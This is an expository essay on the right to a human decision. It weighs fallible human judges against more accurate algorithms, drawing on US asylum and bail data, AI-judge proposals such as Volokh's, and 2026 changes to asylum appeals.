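# Why a Fallible Human May Be Preferred to a More Accurate Machine in Decisions About Rights

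## The question and the argument

The right to a human decision is a proposed legal or moral right to have important decisions about oneself made by another person rather than by a machine alone. The legal scholar Aziz Huq observed in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that the proposal has gained attention because state agencies increasingly rely on software in matters such as welfare, employment and bail. Much of the debate concerns machines that make bad mistakes, but the hardest case is a machine that makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace.

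Suppose a woman has applied for asylum and faces deportation if she loses. She can go before a human judge, whose ruling a higher court can reverse. Or she can have a machine rule on her file, which it would do with fewer errors than the judge, but its ruling would be final. If all that matters is her chance of a correct ruling, she should probably choose the machine, so anyone who thinks she should still have the judge needs a reason other than habit.

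### Terms

Her case involves a *rights decision*, which determines what a person has a legal or moral claim to, or what others may take from them. A prison sentence and the withdrawal of someone's unemployment benefit are also rights decisions. A cancer diagnosis is not, but a refusal to pay for the treatment would be.

An *automated decision* is one whose content is determined by a machine, with no person judging the individual case. A decision about benefits is automated if a program compares claims with tax records and sends out the letter itself, but not if an official reads the program's output, looks at the claim and makes up their own mind. People are always involved at some stage, since somebody chose the data and the goal, so Huq takes the dispute to be about whether a human exercises judgment after the machine has classified the particular person. A decision therefore also counts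 as automated if an official simply signs whatever the program recommends.

An *appeal* is a procedure by which the affected person can get a past decision re-examined and changed. The asylum seeker who takes new medical evidence to a higher court is appealing. Appeals need a threshold for how strong the evidence must be. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) sets a low one, requiring only evidence of a serious possibility of error, because that should trigger a review. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes two grounds for appeal. The decision may get the facts wrong, as when a school punishes a student for cheating when she did not cheat, or it may misjudge what the available evidence warranted. The asylum seeker might have either complaint. Her file may have made her look safe when she is in danger, or it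 may have shown the danger and the judge misread it.

*Answerability* and *accountability* are different, though easily confused. A judge is answerable if he made the ruling himself, can give the reasons that led him to it, and others can call on him to defend it. Accountability consists of the institutional arrangements by which someone must explain a decision, repair its harm and face consequences. A ministry is accountable, for example, if it has to reopen the file, pay compensation and discipline the official at fault. It can do all of this even when nobody can give the reasons for the ruling. Similarly, a judge can defend his ruling honestly without ever facing consequences for getting it wrong.

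*Moral understanding* means grasping why something is right or wrong well enough to explain it and apply the reasons to new cases. A judge who understands why nobody should be sent back to torture can see that the reason also applies to a man whose torturers belong to a militia, even if every precedent concerns governments. An official who has only memorised a list of dangerous countries cannot work this out from the list. *Moral deference* means adopting a correct moral view because a reliable source holds it, without seeing the reasons for it. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, a person who defers in this way lacks.

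### The argument in four premises

The case for the human judge runs as follows.

1. A rights decision can be better or worse in how someone makes it, as well as in its result.
2. Appeal, answerability and a grasp of the stakes are three goods of this kind.
3. Humans can supply these goods, and machines cannot, or cannot fully.
4. In some rights decisions, these goods outweigh a loss of accuracy.

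It follows that in those decisions a human should decide, although a machine would err less.

Plato's contrast between two kinds of doctor, with which the philosopher John Tasioulas opens *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2024), illustrates Premise 1. One doctor treats slaves, prescribes from trial and error, explains nothing and hurries to the next patient. The other treats free citizens, questions them, teaches them about their illness and prescribes nothing until they consent. Plato's speakers think the second doctor is far better, but he also learns from his patients and so may cure more of them, which means the preference for him may partly reflect better results. *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas 2022) offers a clearer case by comparing cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient may care only that the diagnosis is right. A defendant sentenced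 by a robot seems to lose something even if the sentence is less biased than a human's would have been, and Tasioulas attributes the loss to a lack of reciprocity between fellow citizens. The opposing view, which the legal futurist Richard Susskind calls outcome-thinking, is that we should focus on the outputs and benefits people get from judges and stop worrying about how judges produce them.

Of the goods in premise 2, the grasp of the stakes most needs explanation. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) ties it to *recognition respect*, the respect people are owed as persons, whatever their merits. On Susienka's view, a person facing life in prison or the refusal of a life-saving treatment deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for that particular life. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and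 Henderson (2019) draw on democratic theory to reach a similar view, that those who judge should be people who could themselves be put on trial, so that they decide each case aware that they might have been the one judged.

Premise 3 is the easiest to challenge, partly because the asylum seeker's choice combines a kind of decision-maker with a rule about finality. A machine's rulings need not be final. A state could let her appeal to a second machine or to a human judge, which would give her an appeal without a human at the first stage. It would matter a good deal whether the reviewer looked at her case afresh or only confirmed that the system performed as designed. Still, of the three goods, appeal is the one that defenders of the machine can most easily include in their own proposal.

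In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, the law professor Courtney Cox (2026) argues that human judges provide less answerability than people suppose, even though it looks like a safer ground for preferring them. Cox imagines a conscientious judge torn evenly between two theories of what a judge ought to do. One favours the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both hold that ruling for the wrong side would be an obvious and serious wrong. The judge may rationally toss a coin, but he may not rationally say so in the opinion, because both theories agree that the case is not evenly balanced. So he publishes reasons that support the winning side, although the coin decided the case. Cox thinks the same mismatch between published and actual reasons arises when a judge leans one way and resolves the doubt by subtler means. If Cox is right, the demand for a decision-maker's actual reasons does not clearly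 favour humans. The argument does not affect the rest of answerability, because there is still a judge who made the ruling and whom others can call on to defend it.

A parallel dispute concerns understanding. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that even an AI system that accurately predicted a good judge's ruling would reach the right outcome with the wrong rationale, because it would rely on correlations, including patterns of syntax in legal texts. But Ebrahimi Afrouzi does not defend human judges in every case. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies to Brennan-Marquez and Henderson that role reversal serves further ends, which a system of AI judges might achieve in another way.

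### The better-decision argument

The main rival view, which Cox calls the Better Decision Argument, is that people are owed the best available decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. In Cox's reconstruction, its proponents start from the fact that the people who built the machine already put human judgment into it, so the demand for a human decision is really a demand for a human at the moment when the system is applied to an individual. They then argue that the reasons for wanting a human there, such as freedom from bias or dignity, describe qualities the decision should have. Whether a machine can deliver those qualities is a technical question, and if it can deliver more of them than a human would, the person should get the machine's decision.

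Bias is error that leans systematically in one direction, as when an automated asylum system wrongly refuses applicants from one region more often than others. That is a reason to repair the system, not to bring back human judges, who may have the same bias and who add noise, the unwanted variation between decisions that should be alike. Cary Coglianese, another law professor, makes the general point in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that if machines do better in the relevant respects, there is at least an initial case against any right to lower-quality human work.

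This version of the rival view is consistent with premise 1, because Huq's proposed right is to a well-calibrated machine that respects due process, privacy and equality, so the machine must be good in more than its results. The view conflicts with premise 3, because it holds that each supposed human good is a specification that engineers might one day meet. A blunter version, on which only results count, conflicts with premise 1. Someone who concedes that machines will always fall a little short on answerability or grasp can still deny premise 4.

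Huq and Cox also disagree about how far the rival view reaches. Huq exempts decisions that call for morally charged judgment, which is a large exemption, since even deciding what counts as persecution is partly a moral matter. Cox doubts that the exemption will last. Huq was writing in 2020, before software could produce a plausible judicial opinion from the parties' briefs, and the reasoning that worked for simpler decisions, comparing the errors on each side and choosing the better performer, seems to apply here too. Cox objects to the rival view on other grounds. A right to the better decision is little comfort to people who are unsure what "better" means, and a builder who fixes one theory of good judging in the machine has ignored that uncertainty. This objection weakens the rival view more than it supports the human judge, who may be just as unsure.

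### Two kinds of value

A good has *instrumental* value when it leads to better results, and *non-instrumental* value when it matters even if results do not improve. An appeal can have both kinds of value. It corrects mistakes, and it gives the asylum seeker a way to contest what the state has done to her, which she might reasonably want even if she were sure to lose again.

The instrumental case for human review depends on circumstances. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* describes a hypothetical appeal system for school grades, used mostly by wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. Fallible human reviewers grant some of these appeals, and the total number of wrong grades goes up.

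Instrumental value cannot support the argument by itself for another reason. Suppose the machine makes fewer errors than the human system does, even with appeals included. The comparison then already accounts for whatever appeals add to accuracy, and the machine is still more accurate. Premise 4 must therefore rest on non-instrumental value or on benefits outside the individual case. Susienka suggests one such benefit, which is that people who have to apply a law to a person in front of them keep asking whether the law is a good one.

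Some non-instrumental arguments also favour machines. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) starts from theories that define freedom and equality as the absence of human domination and hierarchy, and argues that removing officials' discretion makes a society freer and more equal. Coglianese, following Huq, adds that a hurried hearing in which a powerful stranger airs a person's failings may be less dignified than an impersonal calculation.

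### Which machine?

Everything so far depends on whether the human is compared with a worse machine, a better one or a flawless one. If the machine is worse, the human is preferable on accuracy alone, and none of the four premises is needed. Complaints about faulty data or crude predictions belong to this case. They are often justified, but they no longer apply once someone builds a system that is more accurate than the judges.

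Whether a machine is better than a human judge depends on the errors that remain after appeals. Let *h* be the share of cases the judge gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that appeals correct, and *w* the share of sound rulings that appeals wrongly overturn. The share of cases still wrong at the end is *h*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *h*)*w*. Suppose the judge errs in 100 cases out of 1,000, and appeals correct 40 of those errors but wrongly overturn 10 sound rulings. That leaves 70 errors. A machine with 80 final errors is more accurate than the judge alone but less accurate than the court system as a whole. The argument is tested only by a machine with fewer than 70 final errors, such as one with 50.

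Appeal still matters in that comparison, because 50 people have received a wrong ruling and have no remedy. A flawless machine would leave nothing to correct, so the case for a human decision-maker would depend more on answerability and grasp. Susienka argues that the loss of recognition remains even where human experts agree that every decision was right. On this view, somebody should own a decision even when there is no mistake to account for. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, similarly want to keep some judgments human even if machines become superior "in every utilitarian sense". But the idea of a flawless machine may not always be coherent. Tasioulas argues in a 2022 essay that some decisions involve values that no common scale can rank, so several answers are acceptable and none is best. In such cases, part of what looks like human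 error is permissible variation.

Showing that human judgment has some value is much easier than showing that it should be preferred overall. Tasioulas strongly defends the importance of answerability and reciprocity, but says in the abstract of the chapter on the rule of law that they do not by themselves prove AI should never replace judges. Susienka claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases and leaves the boundary to public deliberation. Defending Premise 4 takes more than either of these positions provides, because it requires specifying the decisions in which having a human judge justifies the extra errors. With the figures above, keeping the human court gives all 1,000 people a judge who can answer to them, but it also produces 20 more wrong results, and some of those 20 people are deported when they had a right to stay.

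## US asylum and bail judges: how fallible human decisions are

Anyone willing to accept more errors to have a human judge needs to know how often human judges make mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from two groups of American judges: immigration judges, who decide whether asylum seekers may stay in the country, and bail judges, who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail.

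### Refugee roulette

To win asylum in the United States, applicants must show a well-founded fear of persecution in their own country. Their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group must be at least one central reason for the persecution. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examined how often officials granted such claims. Its data, mostly from 1999 to 2005, included 133,000 decisions by asylum officers, who interview many applicants first, and 140,000 by immigration judges, who take the cases that officers do not grant.

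Two judges may have different grant rates because they hear different kinds of case, so Ramji-Nogales and colleagues narrowed the comparison in stages. They began with fifteen countries whose nationals often win asylum. They then compared judges only with colleagues in the same court, because Orlando might attract stronger claims than Atlanta. Administrators in each court assign cases to balance workloads, without looking at the merits, so assignment is close to random. Finally, the researchers compared colleagues on applicants of a single nationality and left out any judge with fewer than fifty such cases. According to TRAC, a research organisation that collects immigration court records, judges who hear enough randomly assigned cases should each get about the same mix of strong and weak claims. Large gaps between them must then have some other cause.

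In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another judge in the same building granted it to 88%. Two New York judges who shared a suite of offices granted asylum to 5% and 96% of Albanian applicants. These are the extremes, but half of the Miami judges granted either fewer than 15% or more than 45% of Colombian claims, compared with a court average of 30%.

Grant rates cannot show which judge is right. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that an outlier may be deciding fairly while most of the court is too harsh. But the rates can be used to calculate a minimum error rate. If the two Miami judges had ruled on the same 100 Colombian cases at their usual rates, they would have disagreed about at least 88 − 5 = 83 of them. If every case has one correct answer, one of the two judges is wrong in each of those 83 cases, so their average error rate is at least 83% /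 2 = 41.5%. Deciding by coin toss would give an average error rate of 50%. Most pairs of judges had closer grant rates, and the calculation does not count errors that both judges share.

Grant rates varied with judges' sex and work history. Female judges granted 53.8% of asylum claims and male judges 37.3%. Judges who had never worked for the immigration enforcement agencies granted 48.2%, while those with eleven or more years there granted 31.3%. In *U.S. Asylum System* (2008), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also reported significant variation between courts and judges. In a later and much larger analysis, covering nearly six million immigration court proceedings, partisanship and inconsistency between judges statistically accounted for about 59% of the variation in decisions, leaving at most about two-fifths for everything else, including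 the merits of the claims.

### Bias and three kinds of noise

The Miami figures measure noise and reveal little about bias. If every Miami judge demanded more documents than the law requires, they might agree perfectly and wrongly refuse the same people. Comparing judges is enough to detect noise, but detecting that bias would require independent knowledge of which applicants deserved asylum.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish three kinds of noise in their 2021 book *Noise*, and asylum decisions provide examples of each.

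*Level noise* is variation in how severe judges are on average. One Miami judge granted 27 of the 958 claims he heard from the fifteen countries, or about 3%, while a colleague granted 75%.

*Pattern noise* arises when judges respond differently to particular kinds of case, even if they are equally severe overall. In one regional asylum office, only one officer in eleven had a grant rate far from the office average across the main countries. For Indian applicants, however, 15 of the 39 officers were far from the average, and their grant rates ranged from 3% to 88%. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that the officers may have disagreed about how much persecution there was in India, or how common fraud was among Indian applicants.

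*Occasion noise* is variation within one judge, who might decide the same case differently on another day because of tiredness, mood or the previous case. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites evidence that judges sometimes commit the gambler's fallacy. After granting one claim, they become a little less likely to grant the next, as if a run of similar rulings had to end.

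For judgments on a numerical scale, such as the length of a sentence or the probability of persecution, the average squared error equals bias² + noise². Bias is the average error, and noise² is the sum of the squares of level, pattern and occasion noise. Reducing noise therefore reduces error even if nobody knows which way the judges are biased.

This is the core of Sunstein's case for algorithms. A fixed formula returns the same answer to the same inputs every time, so it has no occasion noise. If one formula replaces 225 judges, the level and pattern noise between them disappears too. Bias remains, but an agency can try to correct it by changing one formula instead of retraining 225 people. The argument is strong, but consistent decisions can still be wrong. A program that refused every applicant would have no noise. A single formula also makes the same mistake about everyone in the same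 position, whereas an applicant who loses before one judge may find that a second judge sees the case differently.

### Bail judges and a predictive model

Asylum records show how often judges disagree, but seldom who was right. Bail is easier to study because the question is narrower, and when a defendant is released, we can later see whether they came back to court.

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this fact in a 2018 study of New York City judges, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe in detail. Kleinberg's team trained a model on past cases to predict misconduct before trial, mainly failure to appear in court. The model consisted of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Its inputs were the facts on record, such as age, charges and criminal history.

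The *selective-labels problem* makes it hard to compare an algorithm fairly with the judges. Researchers can see what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done if they had gone free. They cannot simply assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released people with similar records. The judge may have jailed a man because of something missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo or a threat he made in the courtroom, and in that case he was more dangerous than his record suggests.

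Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that New York assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge 80. Random assignment makes the two groups of 100 alike. The model then picks out the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. Because all 90 were released, the researchers know how they behaved and can calculate how much misconduct would have remained if those ten had stayed in jail. They can then compare the result with the misconduct among the strict judge's 80. They have no such record for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so they repeated the simulation under a range of assumptions about how dangerous these people were.

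Compared with the judges' decisions, the model's simulated release rules cut misconduct by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more misconduct. They could do this while reducing racial disparities. Strict judges drew their extra detainees from the whole range of predicted risk instead of jailing the next most dangerous people. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Sunstein suggested that this is availability bias, the habit of judging by whatever comes most easily to mind.

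The researchers also trained a model to predict what the judges would decide, rather than what defendants would do. Following this model's predictions would have reduced crime more than following the judges' actual decisions. The model copied the judges' general policy, including its mistakes, but left out much of their variation from case to case, which apparently did more harm than good.

These gains come from simulations, not from a court that adopted the model. Judges may also care about more than missed court dates, such as a defendant's job or family, although Kleinberg and colleagues found that their results held when they checked for employment and marital status. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges with an algorithm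 only where they made such mistakes was a clear improvement. Whether replacing them in every case was better depended on how one weighs unnecessary jailing against misconduct by people on release.

### Where judges did as well or better

Most courts that use risk scores have simpler tools than Kleinberg's model, usually based on older statistical methods and a few factors. One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found that six such pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of accuracy. This measure is the probability that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who later offends than to a randomly chosen person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

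Some judges can outperform risk assessment tools. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the decisions of judges working alone to the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American score built from nine factors. The tool misclassified more defendants than the judges did and more often wrongly treated people as likely to reoffend, which would have led to unnecessary cash bail. In the study's field experiment, judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time and did no better or worse than judges who did not see them.

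Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied judges who overrode an algorithm's advice. A minority outperformed it, apparently because they used relevant details the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances in the case file. The judges who did worse relied on poor signals and were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts misconduct. The study covered only 62 judges, but it suggests that the extra information available to humans helps some judges and misleads others.

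In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether simple formulas could reproduce judges' decisions. They examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates chose between a personal bond, which frees the defendant without payment in advance, and a secured bond, which the defendant must pay or finance before release. For each magistrate, the researchers built decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, pending cases and earlier warrants. They collected all the small trees that fitted the magistrate's record about equally well, and called a decision unexplainable if every one of those trees predicted it incorrectly.

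Between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's decisions were unexplainable in this sense. The trees matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions of 17 magistrates. That is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting that the magistrate would refuse a personal bond would have been right in 82.5% of all the cases.

In similar cases, Harris County magistrates agreed with their own earlier decisions 76% of the time, but with one another only about 55% of the time. Two of them disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Much of the inconsistency therefore seems to be level and pattern noise. Each magistrate had a fairly stable policy, but the policies differed, and defendants could not choose which one would apply to them.

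Manchanda and colleagues read the files for a sample of the unexplainable decisions and found a cause for every one. Some resulted from errors in the data and some from charges in other counties, but others depended on details that the magistrate had mentioned and the database did not contain. Equity means departing from a rule where applying it would produce an injustice its makers did not foresee, and it depends on noticing such details. The researchers think people must remain available to correct wrong data and deal with unusual circumstances, and they do not propose replacing magistrates.

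### What prediction leaves out

These studies refute the claim that humans are in general more accurate or more consistent than machines. They don't show whether a machine would decide asylum cases better, which is harder to test because the selective-labels problem is much worse there. Nobody learns what would have happened to a woman who received asylum if the government had sent her home, and courts rarely find out what happened to the people it did send home. Without those outcomes, researchers cannot train or score a model as Kleinberg and colleagues did. They could train one to imitate past rulings, but it would reproduce the policies of the Miami judges, or some average of them.

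Prediction is also only part of the task. An asylum judge has to decide whether the applicant is telling the truth and what would probably happen to her at home, and a good model might help with both. But the judge must also decide how much danger makes a fear well founded, when bad treatment amounts to persecution, and whether, for example, women with violent husbands count as a particular social group. Two judges could agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about these standards. Even bail decisions require such a judgment, since someone must decide whether a 20% risk of flight justifies jail.

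Tasioulas's point that some cases have several acceptable answers can excuse part of the variation in the Miami court, but hardly a gap between grant rates of 5% and 88% under the same statute. A defender of the better-decision argument can also reply that disputed standards favour the machine, because a legislature or a senior court could settle them once, publicly, and have a program apply the result to everyone. This works only as far as somebody can state the standards in advance, and cases keep arising that nobody foresaw. Huq's exemption for morally charged decisions rests on a similar worry.

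Noise has remedies other than automation. In one asylum office that handled many Ethiopian cases, no officer's grant rate was more than 50% above or below the average, and Ramji-Nogales and colleagues think training and supervision may explain why some offices were consistent. They recommended better training and stronger, more independent appeals, and rejected quotas. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky was more resigned. He warned against drastic responses to the disparities, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

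### Appeals in the US asylum system

Stronger appeals would help the case for human judges, since the chance to appeal is one of the benefits supposed to justify some loss of accuracy. Someone who loses before an immigration judge can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, and then to a federal court of appeals. The Board belongs to the Justice Department, and the Attorney General appoints and removes its members. Since 2002, a single member has decided most of its cases, often without a written analysis. The federal courts must accept the Board's findings of fact unless any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to find otherwise.

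Appeals don't remove luck either. In 2004 and 2005, one federal appeals court was about twelve times as likely as another to rule for asylum seekers from the same group of countries. Schrag wrote a book with David Ngaruri Kenney, an applicant who had survived torture and a near execution. Kenney lost before the judge with the lowest grant rate in her court, then before a single Board member, and then in the federal circuit that sent the fewest cases back. After he was forced to return to Africa, he was nearly murdered again.

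Having a lawyer makes a big difference at the first hearing, but the government does not provide one. In the immigration courts of the early 2000s, about a third of asylum seekers had no lawyer. They won 16.3% of the time, compared with 45.6% for those who had one. Lawyers may choose stronger cases, but the gap persisted when Ramji-Nogales and colleagues controlled for the other factors they had measured.

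Appeals have become harder to pursue in 2026. Throughout 2025, people had 30 days to appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals. In February 2026 the Justice Department issued an interim rule, the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), which let the Board choose whether to review a case on its merits. In March, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the rule's central provisions in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026). The judge objected to how the department had made the rule, not to its content. After considering 1,615 public comments, the department published a final rule on November 17 that restores those provisions from December 17 (Valdez, 2026, *United States to Reinstate Immigration Appeal Restrictions on December 17*).

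*The BIA Appeal Deadline Becomes 10 Days on December 17* (Lerner, 2026) reports that most people will have ten days to appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals. Asylum seekers will usually keep the 30 days, but not if the judge refused their claim under certain bars, such as the one for people who applied more than a year after arriving. The Board will ignore any argument missing from the initial notice of appeal. It will also dismiss appeals by default within fifteen days of filing, unless a majority of its permanent members votes within ten days to accept the case. In a separate ruling on November 23, *Matter of Gomez Pacheco*, the Board held that it has no power to excuse a late appeal, however good the reason.

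Other changes affect the hearing before an appeal. In July the government began moving asylum claims directly to immigration judges from the office where trained officers interview applicants. Officials said it could transfer up to 444,724 cases (Tiku, 2026, *Asylum seekers could be sent directly to deportation court under new rule*). Those applicants lose one of their two chances to make their case. The Board has also allowed judges to refuse some asylum claims without a full hearing, Pena (2026) reported in October in *Immigration Judges Now Have Authority to Dismiss Asylum Claims Without Hearings*.

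The government's reason is the backlog. Slow appeals make people with good claims wait years for an answer, and give people with bad claims more time. The department also says that the Board can still examine the file when it summarily dismisses an appeal, and only avoids having to justify the result at length. Even so, an appeal that ends by default corrects fewer mistakes. More errors then become final, which makes it easier for a machine to do better. The applicant also has little evidence that anyone has reconsidered her case.

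These limits exist because institutions decide whether to provide an appeal, not because the first judge is human. When the Board dismisses an asylum seeker's appeal by default, she may still be able to petition a federal court, but the petition does not automatically stop her deportation.

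## Eugene Volokh's proposal for an AI judge

Kleinberg's bail model could predict whether a defendant would return to court, but it could not apply the law or explain a ruling to the person who lost. In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) considers a program that could do both. He argues that we should in principle accept it as a judge, however it arrives at its rulings, if its opinions persuade experts at least as often as human judges' opinions do and if engineers can protect it from hackers.

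In 2019 this was a thought experiment, but lawyers now argue about it as a practical matter. Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer whom Cox quotes, tested language models on real briefs in 2024 and said that Anthropic's Claude could already do the job of a Supreme Court justice. James Grimmelmann and colleagues (2026) reject the view that such models are good enough for judges to trust with interpreting the law. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in 2023 that he was sure judges were not about to become obsolete. The legal writer David Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, thinks replacing them is riskier than it might seem. A 2019 magazine story that Estonia was developing a robot judge still circulates, although its justice ministry says it never had such a project.

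### The John Henry test

Volokh proposes a modified version of the contest in the American folk song about John Henry, a railway worker who races a steam drill. One program competes against, say, ten average performers on ten tasks, and a panel of ten experts grades the work without knowing which contestant is the machine. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. To test an AI judge, all the contestants would write opinions in the same cases, and the experts might be retired judges.

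The program only has to match the average because it would replace average workers, not the best ones. Volokh calls this the "Ordinary Schlub Criterion". The average depends on the job, so a candidate for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges. Even then, a program that made as many mistakes as human judges could pass. Volokh would still favour it because it would be quicker and cheaper, which would help people who cannot afford to go to court now.

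Each expert has to say whether an opinion persuaded them that its result was legally correct. An expert who admires the craft of an opinion but still disagrees with it doesn't count as persuaded. Volokh tests for persuasion rather than correctness because lawyers disagree about what is correct, and some doubt that every legal question has one right answer. He asks how you can sensibly call a machine a bad judge if it keeps persuading you that its rulings are right.

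This standard also suggests how to build the machine. A program that can write a winning brief for either side can write the strongest opinion for each possible result. It then needs only a way to estimate how persuasive each opinion would be, so that it can choose the result with the most persuasive one. In an asylum case, it would draft one opinion granting the claim and another refusing it, then issue the one it predicts the experts would find more convincing.

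Persuasion can be manipulation. Volokh answers that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled persuaders, but those persuaders were human advocates. A program that searches a vast number of drafts for the one most likely to convince the judges may find weaknesses that no advocate ever found.

Volokh uses a different test for questions of fact, since a convincing account of what happened can be false. The contestants would study recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers already know the truth, perhaps because irrefutable evidence turned up later. Volokh concedes that these cases are not entirely representative. That matters a good deal for asylum, where the main question is often whether the applicant is telling the truth and nobody finds irrefutable evidence either way.

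### Promoting the machine

Under Volokh's proposal, a program would start by drafting opinions for human judges to check. If they almost never had to change anything, and the program also passed the John Henry test, a court could promote it to judge, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner. The firm then stops reviewing each brief and relies on a single judgment about the lawyer who writes them. Businesses could try AI judges in private arbitration first. Volokh thinks using them in most American courts would require constitutional amendments.

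Promoting the program to judge would remove some human prejudices, such as a judge's bias toward charismatic people or toward lawyers who gave to the judge's election campaign. It would also remove the last person who looks at the individual case. The experts approved the program based on other people's cases, and none of them has read the asylum seeker's file. This loss is easy to miss in the comparison with a law firm, because a client can still ask the new partner to defend a particular brief.

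### Does the process matter?

Volokh compares two imaginary machines to show why the process should not matter. Judge Hal applies legal rules its programmers wrote into it. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the binding precedents, which is nothing like following a rule in the ordinary sense. Volokh says we should prefer Robby if its opinions persuade the experts more often. He values a human judge's oath and sense of responsibility because they tend to produce sound rulings, so he thinks we can do without them if a machine produces sound rulings in some other way.

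Susskind's outcome-thinking leads to the same conclusion. The "AI fallacy," as he calls it, is the assumption that machines can do human work only by copying human methods. His examples include Lex Machina, which apparently predicts the results of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do. It relies on data about more than 100,000 past cases, such as the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claims. This is useful to a company deciding whether to sue. But if a court used the system to decide cases, a company might lose because of the law firm it had hired. The company would then have a fair complaint, even if a good judge would have ruled the same way.

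Volokh could reply that no expert would accept an opinion that cited the choice of law firm. But the experts see only the opinion, so a program could base its decision on the law firm and write an opinion about the patent.

Tasioulas therefore distinguishes a ruling that merely conforms to the law from one that complies with it. A ruling conforms if its result is the one the law requires, and it complies if the law also guided the decision. Tasioulas wants compliance because he thinks the rule of law is meant to let people take clear, stable, published laws into account when they decide how to act. This respects their rational autonomy, which is the capacity to step back from their impulses, weigh the reasons and act on the conclusion. People who have planned around the published law can reasonably expect officials to decide by it too.

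He offers the analogy of someone who might want to choose their own spouse even if they believed that a wise parent or a government data analyst would choose better. The example shows that people can reasonably care about how a decision is made as well as about the result. It doesn't show that making their own choice always matters more than a good marriage.

### Four questions about an explanation

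Tasioulas asks four questions about any explanation of a machine's ruling. Suppose a program has refused the asylum seeker's claim.

An explanation for an AI system's decision may be unavailable because a company keeps its algorithm secret, or because even the engineers don't know why the system reached its result. Tasioulas expects a trade-off between power and explainability, because more powerful systems tend to be more opaque.

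A list of several million numerical weights might fully describe the calculation, but neither she nor her lawyer could understand it.

An explanation of a program's ruling may not justify it. Researchers found that a program for telling wolves from huskies relied on the snow in the pictures. Its answers were mostly right, but for a bad reason. A program might similarly refuse the asylum seeker because her file shares a quirk of wording with the files of applicants whom judges refused in the past. She could understand that explanation and still have no reason to accept the ruling.

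The program may supply a good legal argument that had no effect on its ruling. In some systems, one model decides and another writes the explanation. Tasioulas compares such an explanation to fool's gold.

Volokh accepts that his AI judge might fail on this last point, since the reasons it gives would support its ruling but need not be why it ruled that way. He thinks human judges are much the same. People often believe a witness without being able to say why, and then look for an explanation that others will accept.

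But Volokh also says we would condemn a judge who chose the ruling most likely to please voters and then wrote a legal opinion to make it look legally justified. His AI judge similarly chooses the ruling most likely to persuade a panel. Unlike voters, who may not assess legal arguments, the panel does. This is a real safeguard, but it depends on how well the panel assesses them.

Cox gives a practical reason to care about the true cause of a ruling. If the asylum seeker lost because of the wording of her file, another applicant with the same history and a better-worded file might win. The published reasons would then mislead anyone who used them to predict the next case, and they would conceal that the program treats similar people differently. This problem is easier to test for in a machine, because investigators can change the wording, run the file again and see whether the result changes.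 They can't do that with a judge, who remembers the case.

### The right result for the wrong reason

Ebrahimi Afrouzi goes further than Tasioulas and argues that no amount of progress could make an AI system a proper judge. The argument uses two imaginary creatures. A Martian knows the position of every particle in the universe and can work out exactly what ink a human judge's printer will put on the page. A "syntax monster" makes the same predictions from patterns of words in earlier texts. Both predict every judgment word for word, so people give them the judges' jobs.

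Suppose Tom is ordered to pay Chris ten shillings and asks why. The Martian can only tell him how the particles were arranged, and the monster can only tell him which words tend to follow which. Tom wanted to know why he *ought* to pay, and neither answer gives him a reason. This limitation would not matter if the monster replaced an economist who forecasts the markets, because a forecast needs no moral or legal justification.

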